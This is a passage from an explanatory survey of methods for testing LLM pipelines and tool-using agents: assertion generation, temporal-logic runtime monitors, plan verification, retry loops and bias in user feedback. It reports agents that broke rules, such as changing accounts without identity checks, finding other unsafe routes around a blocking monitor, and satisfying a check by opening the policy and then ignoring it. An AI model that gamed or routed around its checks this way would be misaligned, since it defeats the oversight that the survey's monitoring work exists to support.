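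The ninth pipeline, from a fashion startup, had labels from the company's own developer and the longest history, with 16 prompt versions. SPADE had the most difficulty with this pipeline. The simple filter kept 67 assertions, which flagged 97% of the bad outputs but also 88% of the good ones. SPADE kept 40, which was a big improvement because they flagged only 22% of the good outputs, but they also flagged only 62% of the bad ones.

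Even at the average rates, SPADE would raise many false alarms in deployment, where bad outputs are usually rarer than in the test sample. If 50 of 1,000 replies were bad, it would flag about 46 bad replies and 98 good ones at those rates. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers another attempt at the reply, but having a person read each flagged reply would take a lot of staff time. A shop that relied on manual review would want τ well below 25%.

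### Writing checks from a single prompt

Many developers don't have a prompt history to analyse. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) uses single prompts instead. Its dataset contains 2,087 prompts from a May 2024 snapshot of those developers had shared on LangChain's public hub, with 12,623 criteria, about six per prompt. The criteria are English descriptions, such as "the response should not list more than five highlights", rather than executable functions.

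GPT-4o wrote the criteria in three passes. It first drafted a list, using a classification of output requirements from an earlier study that interviewed 51 developers. It then reread the prompt to add anything missing, and finally removed criteria that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check. The extra passes left reviewers much less to correct. In first drafts for 20 prompts, reviewers added an average of 1.35 criteria per list and removed 1.1. In 200 finished lists, they added an average of less than 0.02 per list and removed less than 0.2.

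Vir and colleagues then trained two small open models on 60% of the prompts and compared them with GPT-4o on held-out prompts. The main measure, semantic F1, uses embeddings to match each criterion in the reference and generated lists to the closest one in the other list. It then combines the average similarity for each list into a score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Semantic F1 | Criteria per prompt | Average time |
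|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 0.36 | 28.2 | not reported |
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.41 | 14.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4o, one pass | 0.68 | 7.6 | 8.7 s |
| Mistral 7B, after training | 0.82 | 6.3 | 2.6 s |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 0.82 | 5.5 | 3.6 s |

The trained models scored about 21% higher than GPT-4o and took less than half the time. But GPT-4o's three-pass process produced both the training lists and the reference lists, so the small models had trained on over a thousand examples of the style and length that score well on the test, and GPT-4o had not. The comparison does show that a small model can learn to imitate a slower process.

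The benchmark also contains no pipeline outputs, so it can't show whether the criteria would catch real failures. A developer would still need to turn the criteria into assertions and test those on labelled outputs, as SPADE does. Newer models may well write better lists of criteria in one pass, but those lists would need the same testing.

### Weighting the checks instead of selecting them

In SPADE, a single flag is enough to fail an output. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, give each check a weight instead. Their method asks a model to write 17 LLM judges for the task, and can add some of 48 existing metrics when there are enough labels. It then uses regression to find the combination that best matches human ratings. If X holds the standardised scores from all the checks and y the human ratings, the weights are

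w* = argmax cov(Xw, y)², with ‖w‖ = 1

This method, partial least squares, can handle checks that overlap or outnumber the ratings. By default, AutoMetrics keeps the five checks with the largest weights and refits the model. It then drops any generated judge with a negative weight, since a good score from a judge shouldn't count against an output.

Ryan and colleagues measured how closely each method agreed with human ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. With the model Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics scored higher than every alternative on all five tasks. On product descriptions, for example, it scored 0.38 and an ordinary LLM judge scored 0.27. It was less dependable with GPT-4o mini, scoring −0.03 on travel plans against the ordinary judge's 0.20. The results stopped improving at about 80 labelled examples, similar to the number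 in SPADE's samples.

The AutoMetrics paper also tests the method on an agent, using τ-bench's airline tasks. AutoMetrics learned three checks from 25 tasks, and an automatic prompt optimiser used them to improve the agent. Success on the other 25 tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimiser used the real outcome check. The difference between 72% and 68% is well within the margin of error, and the errors in the airline answer keys make both scores less reliable.

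A weighted score suits qualities that people trade off, such as tone and length, but is a poor fit for strict rules. A friendly, concise reply that exposes a card number should fail however well it does otherwise. Regression also gives no weight to a check that returns the same result for every labelled output, so it would discard the card check that subsumption keeps.

Two methods from 2026 use lists of yes-or-no questions, similar to SPADE's assertions. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) use an LLM to answer the questions and train a separate model, such as a set of decision trees, to turn the answers into a final judgement. Decision trees can represent a strict rule better than a weighted sum can, provided the training labels include examples of the failure.

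*AutoChecklist* (2026) provides several ready-made ways to generate and score such lists. In one test, it scored researchers' replies to conference reviewers. Replies for papers that were later accepted had higher pass rates on the lists from all four generators. This suggests that the lists measure something relevant, but it doesn't show that any particular question is good.

### Where an assertion's authority comes from

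An assertion that rejects replies longer than 25 words could have the same code whether the prompt set that limit or GPT-4 chose it as a reading of "concise". If the prompt set the limit, the developer can point to the prompt to explain it. Otherwise, the only basis for the number is the model's guess.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies with this question in mind. A test oracle is whatever decides if a program's output is correct, and they sorted the oracles by what someone could cite to defend a verdict. The examples here apply their categories to the refund assistant:

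| Source of authority | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written description of intended behaviour | 35 | The refund policy excludes the item |
| Current code or existing tests | 17 | The amount matches what the code pays now |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | A model thinks the refund looks too large |
| Criteria from a person | 7 | A supervisor supplies a rubric |
| A separate implementation | 5 | A second program calculates the same refund |
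| An earlier version | 2 | Last month's release paid the same amount |
| Crashes or malformed output | 0 | The router's call is not valid |

In just over half of the studies (42), the oracle needed no written specification. That makes these oracles easy to apply, but an oracle that relies only on a model's knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. The review covers tests of ordinary software, not LLM systems, so the proportions may differ for compound systems.

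A SPADE assertion usually draws on several of these sources. The requirement comes from the developer's prompt, GPT-4 fills in any details the prompt leaves open, and a person provides the labels used to decide whether to keep the assertion. The labels can show that a 25-word limit is too strict, because the limit will flag good replies. They are much less useful for detecting a check that is too weak.

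Weak checks may be a more common problem than overly strict ones. Mughal and Bilal found that 38 studies reported weak or missing assertions and 11 reported assertions that were too strict, but they caution that how often studies report a fault may not match how often it occurs.

SPADE is vulnerable here because a function that never flags anything has a false failure rate of zero. The check that searches for the word "unrelated" would easily pass the filter. If no other assertion subsumed it, the subsumption version could keep it to guard against a failure missing from the sample.

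As with an outcome check, a developer can test the assertion on an output deliberately written to break the rule, such as a reply with a made-up card number. Only 13 of the 83 studies tested their oracles by planting faults in this way. Most compared their oracles with existing ones, which doesn't show directly whether the new oracles catch bugs.

### What prompt histories and small samples miss

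SPADE assumes that prompt edits record the failures developers have seen. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on this from 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Of the commits (saved sets of code changes) that altered a prompt, 59.7% added features and only 18.9% fixed bugs. These percentages are rough, because a language model classified the commits and similar methods have been only about 51% accurate.

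A prompt edit made for a new feature can still be a good source of assertions because it states a requirement, but it isn't evidence that the model has ever broken that requirement. The reason for an edit is also hard to recover. Only 21.9% of the commit messages mentioned the prompt change, and most of those were as vague as "Update prompts".

Edits can also contradict each other. In one project, the prompt asked for chapters that were "a meaningful length and not short", and a later edit added "Keep it short!" Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed only 15 inconsistencies of this and other kinds. But SPADE reads every edit, so it could produce an assertion for each instruction, and almost any chapter would then fail one of them. The labelled sample should expose the conflict, since the two assertions together would flag most good outputs, but it wouldn't show which instruction the developer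 still wants.

A more basic limit is that a prompt history contains only the requirements somebody thought to write down. If no one at the shop has noticed that customers with two identical items are refunded too much, no prompt edit will address it. Subsumption doesn't help, because it only selects from existing candidate checks.

Small samples also make the false failure rate uncertain. In SPADE's workout pipeline, the selected assertions flagged none of the 19 good outputs, but the true rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. In the contract-negotiation pipeline they flagged five of 27, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 38%. Even these ranges are too optimistic, because the team chose the assertions to do well on those same outputs. A developer can get a fairer estimate by setting aside some labelled outputs until the selection is finished. The labels may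 also need revision, because people often change their criteria as they grade.

Shankar and colleagues designed SPADE for pipelines with a single prompt, and suggest generating assertions for each component as future work. The refund assistant has four prompts, so a developer could run SPADE on each of them. The resulting assertions would still miss the lamp error if each checked only its own component's input and output. The reply that reported the $80 refund contained a dollar sign, the word "sorry" and no card digits, so it would pass all four assertions in the example. An assertion would need to cover several steps of the run to catch the mistake.

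## Assertions that check a whole run

An assertion on a single output can't show whether the steps before it happened in the right order. In the shop's original refund workflow, code fixes the order of the steps. Suppose the shop turns its refund assistant into an agent, with tools for fetching an order, reading the refund policy, calculating a refund and paying it. In one run, the agent fetches the order for the cracked lamp, calculates a refund of $40 and pays it before reading the policy and writing the reply.

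Every call in this run is valid and the customer gets the right amount, so an outcome check passes. But the agent paid before it knew the rules, and it would have paid just as readily for an item that the policy excludes. Of three kinds of assertion, only one catches this:

| The assertion covers | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One output | The payment is a positive amount | Pass |
| The relation between two steps | The amount paid equals the amount calculated | Pass |
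| The order of steps | The agent reads the policy before it pays | Fail |

A few lines of code can compare two amounts in a trace, but such a check only shows that the steps agree. In the original lamp run, the $80 payment matched the line total in the order record, so a check comparing the two would have passed. Rules about the order in which steps happen need a way to express time.

### Temporal logic over finite traces

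Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. The standard version, linear temporal logic (LTL), goes back to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. It treats a run as a row of steps, numbered from 0. A basic statement, such as "this step is a payment", is true at some steps and false at others. If φ and ψ are two statements, the main operators have these meanings at any given step:

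- **X φ (next):** φ is true at the next step.
- **F φ (finally):** φ is true at this step or a later one.
- **G φ (globally):** φ is true at this step and all later ones.
- **φ U ψ (until):** ψ is true at this step or a later one, and φ is true at every step before that.
- **φ W ψ (weak until):** either φ U ψ or G φ is true.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. LTL originally described programs that never stop, but an agent's run ends, so the definitions also have to cover the last step. In the usual finite version, X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step, and F φ is false if φ has not become true by the end.

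"No refund until the policy has been read" becomes

(¬pay) W policy

where ¬ means "not". Here are two traces to test it on:

| Step | Passing trace | Failing trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fetch order | Fetch order |
| 1 | Read policy | Calculate refund |
| 2 | Calculate refund | Pay |
| 3 | Pay | Read policy |
| 4 | Reply | Reply |

In the passing trace, "policy" is true at step 1 and "pay" is false at step 0, the only earlier step, so the formula is true. In the failing trace, "policy" first becomes true at step 3, so "pay" would have to be false at steps 0, 1 and 2, but it is true at step 2. That also makes the alternative, G ¬pay, false, so the whole formula is false.

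The weak version of "until" matters for runs without a refund. If a customer only asks about a delivery date, the agent has no reason to pay or read the refund policy. The formula (¬pay) U policy would fail this run because the agent never reads the policy, but (¬pay) W policy passes it because the agent never pays.

### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adapts this logic to agents that use tools. Each step in a trace holds a tool's name, arguments, result and position. The language adds ready-made statements to the temporal operators. For example, Called(t) is true if tool t appears anywhere in the trace, and CalledWith(t, a) also requires particular arguments. Developers can add their own functions, such as one that compares two amounts.

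AgentLTL can also apply a rule to every item in a list. To require an agent to inspect each item in an order, a developer could write

∀x ∈ items. CalledWith(inspect, {id: x})

The software extracts the items from the trace, substitutes each one for x and tests the results separately.

The ready-made statements need some care. Before(read_policy, pay) is true if the first reading comes before the first payment, but it is false if either tool never runs. Used alone, it would fail an agent that read the policy and correctly refused a refund. The shop would need

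¬Called(pay) ∨ Before(read_policy, pay)

where ∨ means "or".

Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

If the payment rule has weight 4 and four other rules have weight 1 each, a run that breaks only the payment rule scores 0.5. With any weighted score, a team should track strict rules separately.

The same rules work offline, on a finished trace, and online, before each tool call. Online, AgentLTL adds the proposed call to the trace so far and blocks it if it would cause a violation that no later event could repair. For example, it can block a payment before the agent reads the policy. It checks rules like G(pay → F reply), which requires a reply after every payment, only offline, because the reply may still come until the run ends.

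#### The same answer from different procedures

Elkoussy and Perez illustrate the need for such rules with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one run, the agent searches the project and reads a file before answering. In the other, it gives the same answer without looking anything up. A test of the answer can't distinguish the runs, but three rules can: a search must come before the answer, the agent must open a file, and every name or number in the answer must appear in some tool's output.

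The third rule, grounding, was tested on 160 questions about 16 public Python projects. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% correctly, but none of those answers passed the grounding rule. Across the three models tested, accuracy fell from 52.0% on the most popular projects to 24.0% on the least popular. This is consistent with the models recalling code from training, though popular projects may also differ in size and complexity.

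The grounding rule is a rough measure. A refusal passes because it contains no names to check. An LLM judge with access to the traces agreed with the rule 77.6% of the time, but the two would have agreed almost as often by chance, because both rejected most answers.

#### Results for seven models

The main experiment used 12 procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so that models had to follow the instructions and couldn't guess from the names. A program worked out one correct trace for each task and derived the rules from it. Elkoussy and Perez ran each model 360 times in each of three settings:

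- **No enforcement:** they scored the finished run.
- **Block and warn:** the software blocked a violating call and sent the agent a warning.
- **Soft block:** the software did the same, but ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Correct answers, no enforcement | Full-sequence checks passed, no enforcement | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block and warn | Compliance, soft block |
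|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |

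Blocking with a warning raised compliance for five of the seven models but raised accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. Three models complied less under the soft block than with no enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez explain that ending a run removes the chance to recover.

Every model did worst on the full sequence of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer but rarely made the calls in the prescribed order. Some of these violations may be harmless, because the rules came from a single correct trace and a model could have grouped or reordered calls without affecting the result. Qwen3-Next-80B had the best sequence score but answered more than half the tasks incorrectly.

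### What happens when a check fails

The mildest response to a failed assertion is to log it and continue, which is enough for a matter of style. Stopping the run makes sense when breaking the rule would do more harm than leaving the task unfinished. But stopping is also risky. If an agent has cancelled an order but not yet refunded it, stopping would leave the customer with neither the order nor the money. The third response is to retry the step and show the model what went wrong.

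AgentLTL lets developers choose how the software responds to violations of each rule. Under the block-and-warn option, if the agent immediately repeats the identical call, the software treats the repetition as deliberate and lets it through. Models rarely did this in the experiments, but a shop would want a stricter setting for refunds.

Retries also have to happen before a tool acts. Rerunning the reply writer is harmless, but rerunning a refund could pay the customer twice. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a monitor that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. If a call requires authentication and the agent has not yet authenticated the user, the monitor blocks the call and gives the model feedback so it can try again.

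#### DSPy Assertions and the retry loop

DSPy, a framework for building systems from several model calls, made the retry loop a standard programming tool. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) introduced two commands, Assert and Suggest. Each takes a true-or-false condition and an error message. If the condition fails, DSPy reruns the responsible component with the failed output and the error message added to its prompt. After a set number of failed retries, Assert halts the program, while Suggest logs a warning and lets it continue.

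One of their examples checks a relation between steps. A system that answers questions with two searches has to make its second query different from its first, because a repeated query fetches the same passages again. Singhvi and colleagues tested this system and three others on 500 questions each, with GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the results for three of the systems, without and with the retry loop:

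| Output | Condition | Condition met | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from two searches | Queries are short and distinct | 66.2% → 88.0% | Correct answers: 41.6% → 43.0% |
| Quiz questions | Output is valid JSON, a data format | 37.6% → 98.8% | Valid quizzes: 30.5% → 70.5% |
| Tweets | No hashtags | 19.8% → 67.6% | Quality: 30.5% → 30.6% |

The quizzes improved most, probably because a quiz in a broken format is useless whatever its content. The tweets had far fewer hashtags but were no better overall, and the share that stayed faithful to their sources fell from 79.0% to 70.4%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the conditions conflicted, so that correcting an output to meet one made it fail another.

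DSPy's ordinary prompt optimiser, which adds worked examples to the prompt, also raised the share of valid quizzes, to 81.7% without any assertions. Combining the optimiser with retrying raised the share to 87.2%.

DSPy replaced both commands in version 2.6 with two modules, BestOfN and Refine, according to its *Output Refinement* page. Both modules run a component up to N times and stop when an output's score reaches a threshold. After a failed attempt, BestOfN samples again, while Refine also has a model read the failed output and the scoring function's code and write advice for the next attempt. If no attempt reaches the threshold, BestOfN returns the highest-scoring output, so a developer who relied on Assert to halt the program has to write that step separately.

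### Soteria: checking the plan first

Blocking bad calls doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its task by acceptable means. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one on τ-bench where a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and the survey gives it the lowest certainty rating.

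*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is meant to avoid this problem by giving the agent a checked plan to return to. The agent first writes its plan as a small program with branches, and an automated verifier tests whether every path obeys the rules. For example, an airline forbids cancelling a booking after the passenger has flown part of it. A plan that cancels without checking whether any part has been flown fails verification before any tool runs, and the agent has to repair it.

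During the run, a monitor also checks every proposed call. If it blocks one, the agent can look for an alternative in the remaining steps of the plan. Checking plans also helps with rules about later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a monitor can't enforce by checking one call at a time.

Soteria's rules cover relations between steps as well as their order. One rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. This would catch an invented amount, but not a wrong amount copied from the record.

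He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. For Claude Opus 4.6, the results were:

| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Successes, no guardrail | Successes, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

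With Soteria, Opus completed more of the airline and retail tasks and broke no rules. It completed fewer of the file and document tasks, and its success rate on them rose only because so many unguarded runs had broken a rule. Soteria's gains over the best of four alternatives, including no guardrail, ranged from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points across models and benchmarks. Soteria roughly doubled the cost of running Opus on the airline and retail tasks, because the agent wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

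He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that Soteria enforces, so the reported zero violations show that the monitor works, not that the rules capture the airline's policy. A model drafted the rules, and the team then compared them with the policy clause by clause and added missing ones by hand. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 to 41 rules. The team made further corrections while auditing the results, so the rules may suit these tasks better than new ones.

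### Generating rules automatically

SPADE's approach of turning prompt instructions into assertions can be extended to whole runs. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For an airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order or combination of steps. LLM judges then check each trace against these rules, for about two cents per trace.

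Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to runs from τ²-bench. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome, 48 broke at least one rule. The most common violation, messaging the customer in the same turn as a tool call, was minor. AgentPex also found more serious violations, including seven cases in which o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity.

In a small manual check, the instructions fully supported nine of the ten extracted rules, and the tenth had lost a condition. That kind of error could be harmful online if, for example, "no refunds after 30 days" became "no refunds".

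Exact logical formulas seem harder to generate than rules in English. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark where models translated descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Newer systems still attempt such translations, including the one in *MENTOR* (2026), which converts a manual and tool descriptions into temporal-logic checks on every call. Some conditions cannot be translated into formal logic, such as whether a customer reported one broken lamp or two. For these, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a model judge part of the rule's condition.

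#### Mining rules from past runs

Rules can also come from records of what a system has done. An invariant is a property that always holds at a particular point in a program, and invariant mining infers likely invariants from past executions. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known tool, Daikon, which records the values of variables as a program enters and leaves each procedure. It tests these values for 75 kinds of property, such as "x is never zero" or "x is at most y", and keeps the properties that no execution contradicts. It also discards properties that could easily have held by chance.

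A rule that survives may still be true only of the sample. Daikon once reported that a data structure never contained an empty value, but only because the tests had never inserted one. Similarly, if 500 past refunds all involved orders with a single item, a miner would report that the amount paid equals the line total. The statistical evidence would be strong, yet the rule would pass the $80 lamp refund and flag the correct $40 one. Ernst and colleagues point out that such a rule is still useful to a human reader because it reveals a missing test. Here, the shop would learn that it had no examples of partial refunds.

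Work on agent traces has so far produced models of typical behaviour more often than firm rules. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build a state machine, a diagram of which action can follow which. They reduce each message to a short label, such as the tool's name, and create one state per label. They then link two states if the second action directly followed the first in a recorded run, and drop most links that occurred only once.

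The resulting diagrams had 7 to 43 states across 12 datasets and took less than a second to build. Features based on the states predicted which runs would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.94. On τ²-bench, one diagram fitted the runs of four models, so a team might not have to rebuild it after changing models.

But the basic diagram can't express the refund rule, because each state records only the latest action. Suppose many runs read the policy, fetch the order and pay, and many others fetch the order, read the policy and refuse. The diagram then has links from the start to "fetch order" and from "fetch order" to "pay", so it accepts a run that fetches the order and pays without reading the policy. The diagram is also built from failed runs as well as successful ones, so a common mistake becomes part of normal behaviour.

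### Valid runs that break a rule

An agent may do a task well in a way the rules forbid. AgentPex flagged 11 cases where Claude did arithmetic in its message instead of using the required calculator, including the correct sum $248 + $259 = $507. Sharma and colleagues ask whether this is a bug or a feature. False alarms can also be common when the rules are generic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested temporal rules on recorded runs. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), its generic rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

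Narrower rules avoid much of this. The five steps of the refund run have 120 possible orders. A rule copied from one good trace allows only one of them, while (¬pay) W policy allows 60 because it only requires reading the policy before paying. A team can also collect good runs that took different routes, measure the false failure rate on them, and log violations for a while before blocking anything. The team still has to decide which steps are mandatory. For example, an identity check is worth enforcing even when the customer turns out to be genuine.

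### Checks that become targets

Once a system retries until a check passes, the pass rate stops being an independent measure of quality. Suppose 70% of a component's outputs are good, and a check passes all the good ones and half of the bad ones. On the first attempt, 85% of outputs pass, and about 82% of those are good. If the component gets up to three independent attempts, 99.7% of cases end with a pass, but still only 82% of the passing outputs are good. Retrying raised quality from 70% to 82%, but the pass rate now greatly overstates that quality.

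The gap can be wider when the model sees the error message. An agent that repeatedly gets the error "read the policy before paying" can open the policy, ignore it and pay. The order rule would pass because it only checks that the agent called a tool, not that it used the result. Training on the rules carries the same risk. Elkoussy and Perez used the compliance score as half of the reward for training a small model, and its accuracy on two unfamiliar procedures rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. This is good evidence of a real gain because they measured correct answers as well as compliance, although correct answers were also part of the reward.

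A retry loop is still worth having if other measurements stay outside it. The shop can record how often the first attempt passes, which shows whether a new prompt has made the component better or worse. It can also compare a sample of payments with amounts staff worked out by hand, and keep those amounts out of the agent's prompts, retries and training.

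## Human feedback as a test signal

Feedback on the system can come from shop staff who work out refunds by hand and compare them with the assistant's payments, or from customers who click thumbs-down. These are different kinds of evidence. Developers and staff choose which outputs to grade and have some idea of what a good one looks like, whereas end users react to whatever result they got, and many don't react at all.

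A user's reaction is explicit if the user means it as a verdict, like a rating or a complaint. It is implicit if it is a by-product of what the user does next. Implicit reactions cost users no extra effort, so there are more of them, but they are harder to interpret:

| Reaction to the refund assistant | Type | Possible failure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Explicit | The amount was wrong | The assistant correctly refused a refund |
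| Complaint | Explicit | The refund never arrived | The customer misread the policy |
| Rephrasing the request | Implicit | The assistant misunderstood | The customer remembered another detail |
| Staff editing a reply | Implicit | The reply was inaccurate | The editor prefers other wording |
| Abandoning the chat | Implicit | The customer gave up | The customer had what they needed |
| Staff undoing a refund | Implicit | The payment was a mistake | The customer decided to keep the item |

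### Developers' grades in EvalGen

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that uses a developer's grades to choose assertions. EvalGen adapts SPADE's selection method but involves the developer much earlier. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain English. The developer can edit, delete or add criteria, and choose whether code or a model checks each one. Developers who don't yet know what they want can grade at least five outputs first.

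GPT-4 then writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. While the developer waits, EvalGen shows them outputs one at a time to grade with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A final "report card" shows how well the chosen assertions match these grades.

EvalGen treats a thumbs-up as a pass on every criterion, so a candidate that flags a thumbs-up output drops in the ranking. For each criterion, it keeps the candidate with the highest alignment, as long as the false failure rate stays under a limit. If c is coverage and f is the false failure rate, then

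alignment = 2c(1 − f) / (c + 1 − f)

This is the harmonic mean of c and 1 − f, which is low if either is low. An assertion that never flags anything scores zero, whereas SPADE could keep it. But a working check for card numbers also scores zero if no graded reply contains a card number, so you can't tell it from a broken one using the grades.

Shankar and colleagues compared the two tools on summaries of medical calls and on product descriptions:

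| Task | Tool | Assertions | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calls | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical calls | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |

EvalGen needed only 16 grades per task, while SPADE had labels for all 84 or 100 outputs. However, the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves and had already graded every output. Neither tool's assertions were good enough to rely on, because the medical set missed two thirds of the bad outputs and the product set flagged 39% of the good ones.

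### Criteria drift

The more influential result came from a user study in which nine practitioners each spent up to 40 minutes building assertions for a system that extracts well-known names from tweets. Shankar and colleagues found that people needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often worked out their criteria only by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output with a name that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. One of these two twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

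People also meant different things by the same criterion. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the system to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same assertion, which searched for the # character and matched only the second person's grades. When asked whether the assertions aligned with their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

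Criteria drift is a problem for a fixed test set because its labels reflect the grader's criteria on the day of grading. Suppose the shop grades 100 replies in March and passes 80. By June, staff have decided that a reply must also say when the money will arrive. They test a new prompt on the same 100 requests and pass 78 of the replies. The new prompt looks slightly worse than the old one, but it is much better if only 60 of the March replies meet the June criteria. The shop can check this only if it kept the March replies and grades them again.

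The inputs in a test set can therefore stay fixed for longer than the labels. A team can store the version of the criteria with each label, and regrade both the old and the new outputs when the criteria change. Some labels last longer than others. For example, the label that the lamp customer is owed $40 stays correct until the refund policy changes, even if opinions about tone change.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because they depend on the outputs people have seen. One short session with nine people can't establish that. But a new model can produce new kinds of output, so a team that changes models should expect to revisit its criteria.

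### Who gives feedback

End users' ratings have a different problem, which is that the people who leave them are rarely typical users. Suppose the refund assistant handles 10,000 requests and gets 10% of them wrong. Of the 1,000 customers with a failed run, 10% leave a rating, and all 100 ratings are negative. Of the other 9,000, 2% leave a rating, and all 180 are positive. So 100 of the 280 ratings, or 36%, are negative, although only 10% of runs failed.

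In general, if a share f of runs fail, and customers leave a rating after a share q₁ of failed runs and q₀ of the others, then

share of negative ratings = fq₁ / (fq₁ + (1 − f)q₀)

The shop can't calculate f from the ratings without knowing q₁ and q₀. Trends are unreliable too. If a friendlier pop-up raises the share of satisfied customers who leave a rating from 2% to 4%, the negative share falls to 22% even though the assistant is no better.

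A small random sample avoids this. If staff check 200 randomly chosen runs and find 20 failures, the true failure rate is probably between about 7% and 15%. This estimate is much better than the one from 280 volunteered ratings.

Some people don't know they can give feedback. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced chatbot users often abandoned a conversation that was going badly, and one said of giving feedback, "I didn't know it was possible." Those who did respond mostly corrected the latest answer just enough to continue. A shop that relies on feedback may therefore get the least from the customers who need the most help.

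### Errors that users don't see

Customers can't report errors they don't notice. Suppose that customers in the 10,000 runs notice only half of the 1,000 failures. The 500 who notice leave 50 negative ratings, while the other 500 leave ten positive ones, just as satisfied customers would. Negative ratings now make up 50 of 240, or 21%. Unnoticed errors lower the share of negative ratings while selection raises it, and the shop has no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

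Evidence from chatbots suggests that users usually don't signal when a system fails. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One recurring pattern is the "confidence trap", which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes as a user accepting a wrong answer that sounds certain. Some silent users may have noticed the problem and left.

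Potts and Sudhof also replaced the original answers with ones from three newer models. Failures became much rarer, but most of those that remained were still invisible. No user saw the replacement answers, so this evidence is less direct.

People can misjudge even what they experience first-hand. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

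The slowdown finding is out of date. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. They probably also understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Even a randomised trial can therefore suffer from selection bias if participants choose which tasks to submit.

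The earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured is still a reason to be careful with self-reports. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier result.

### Complaints that name no step

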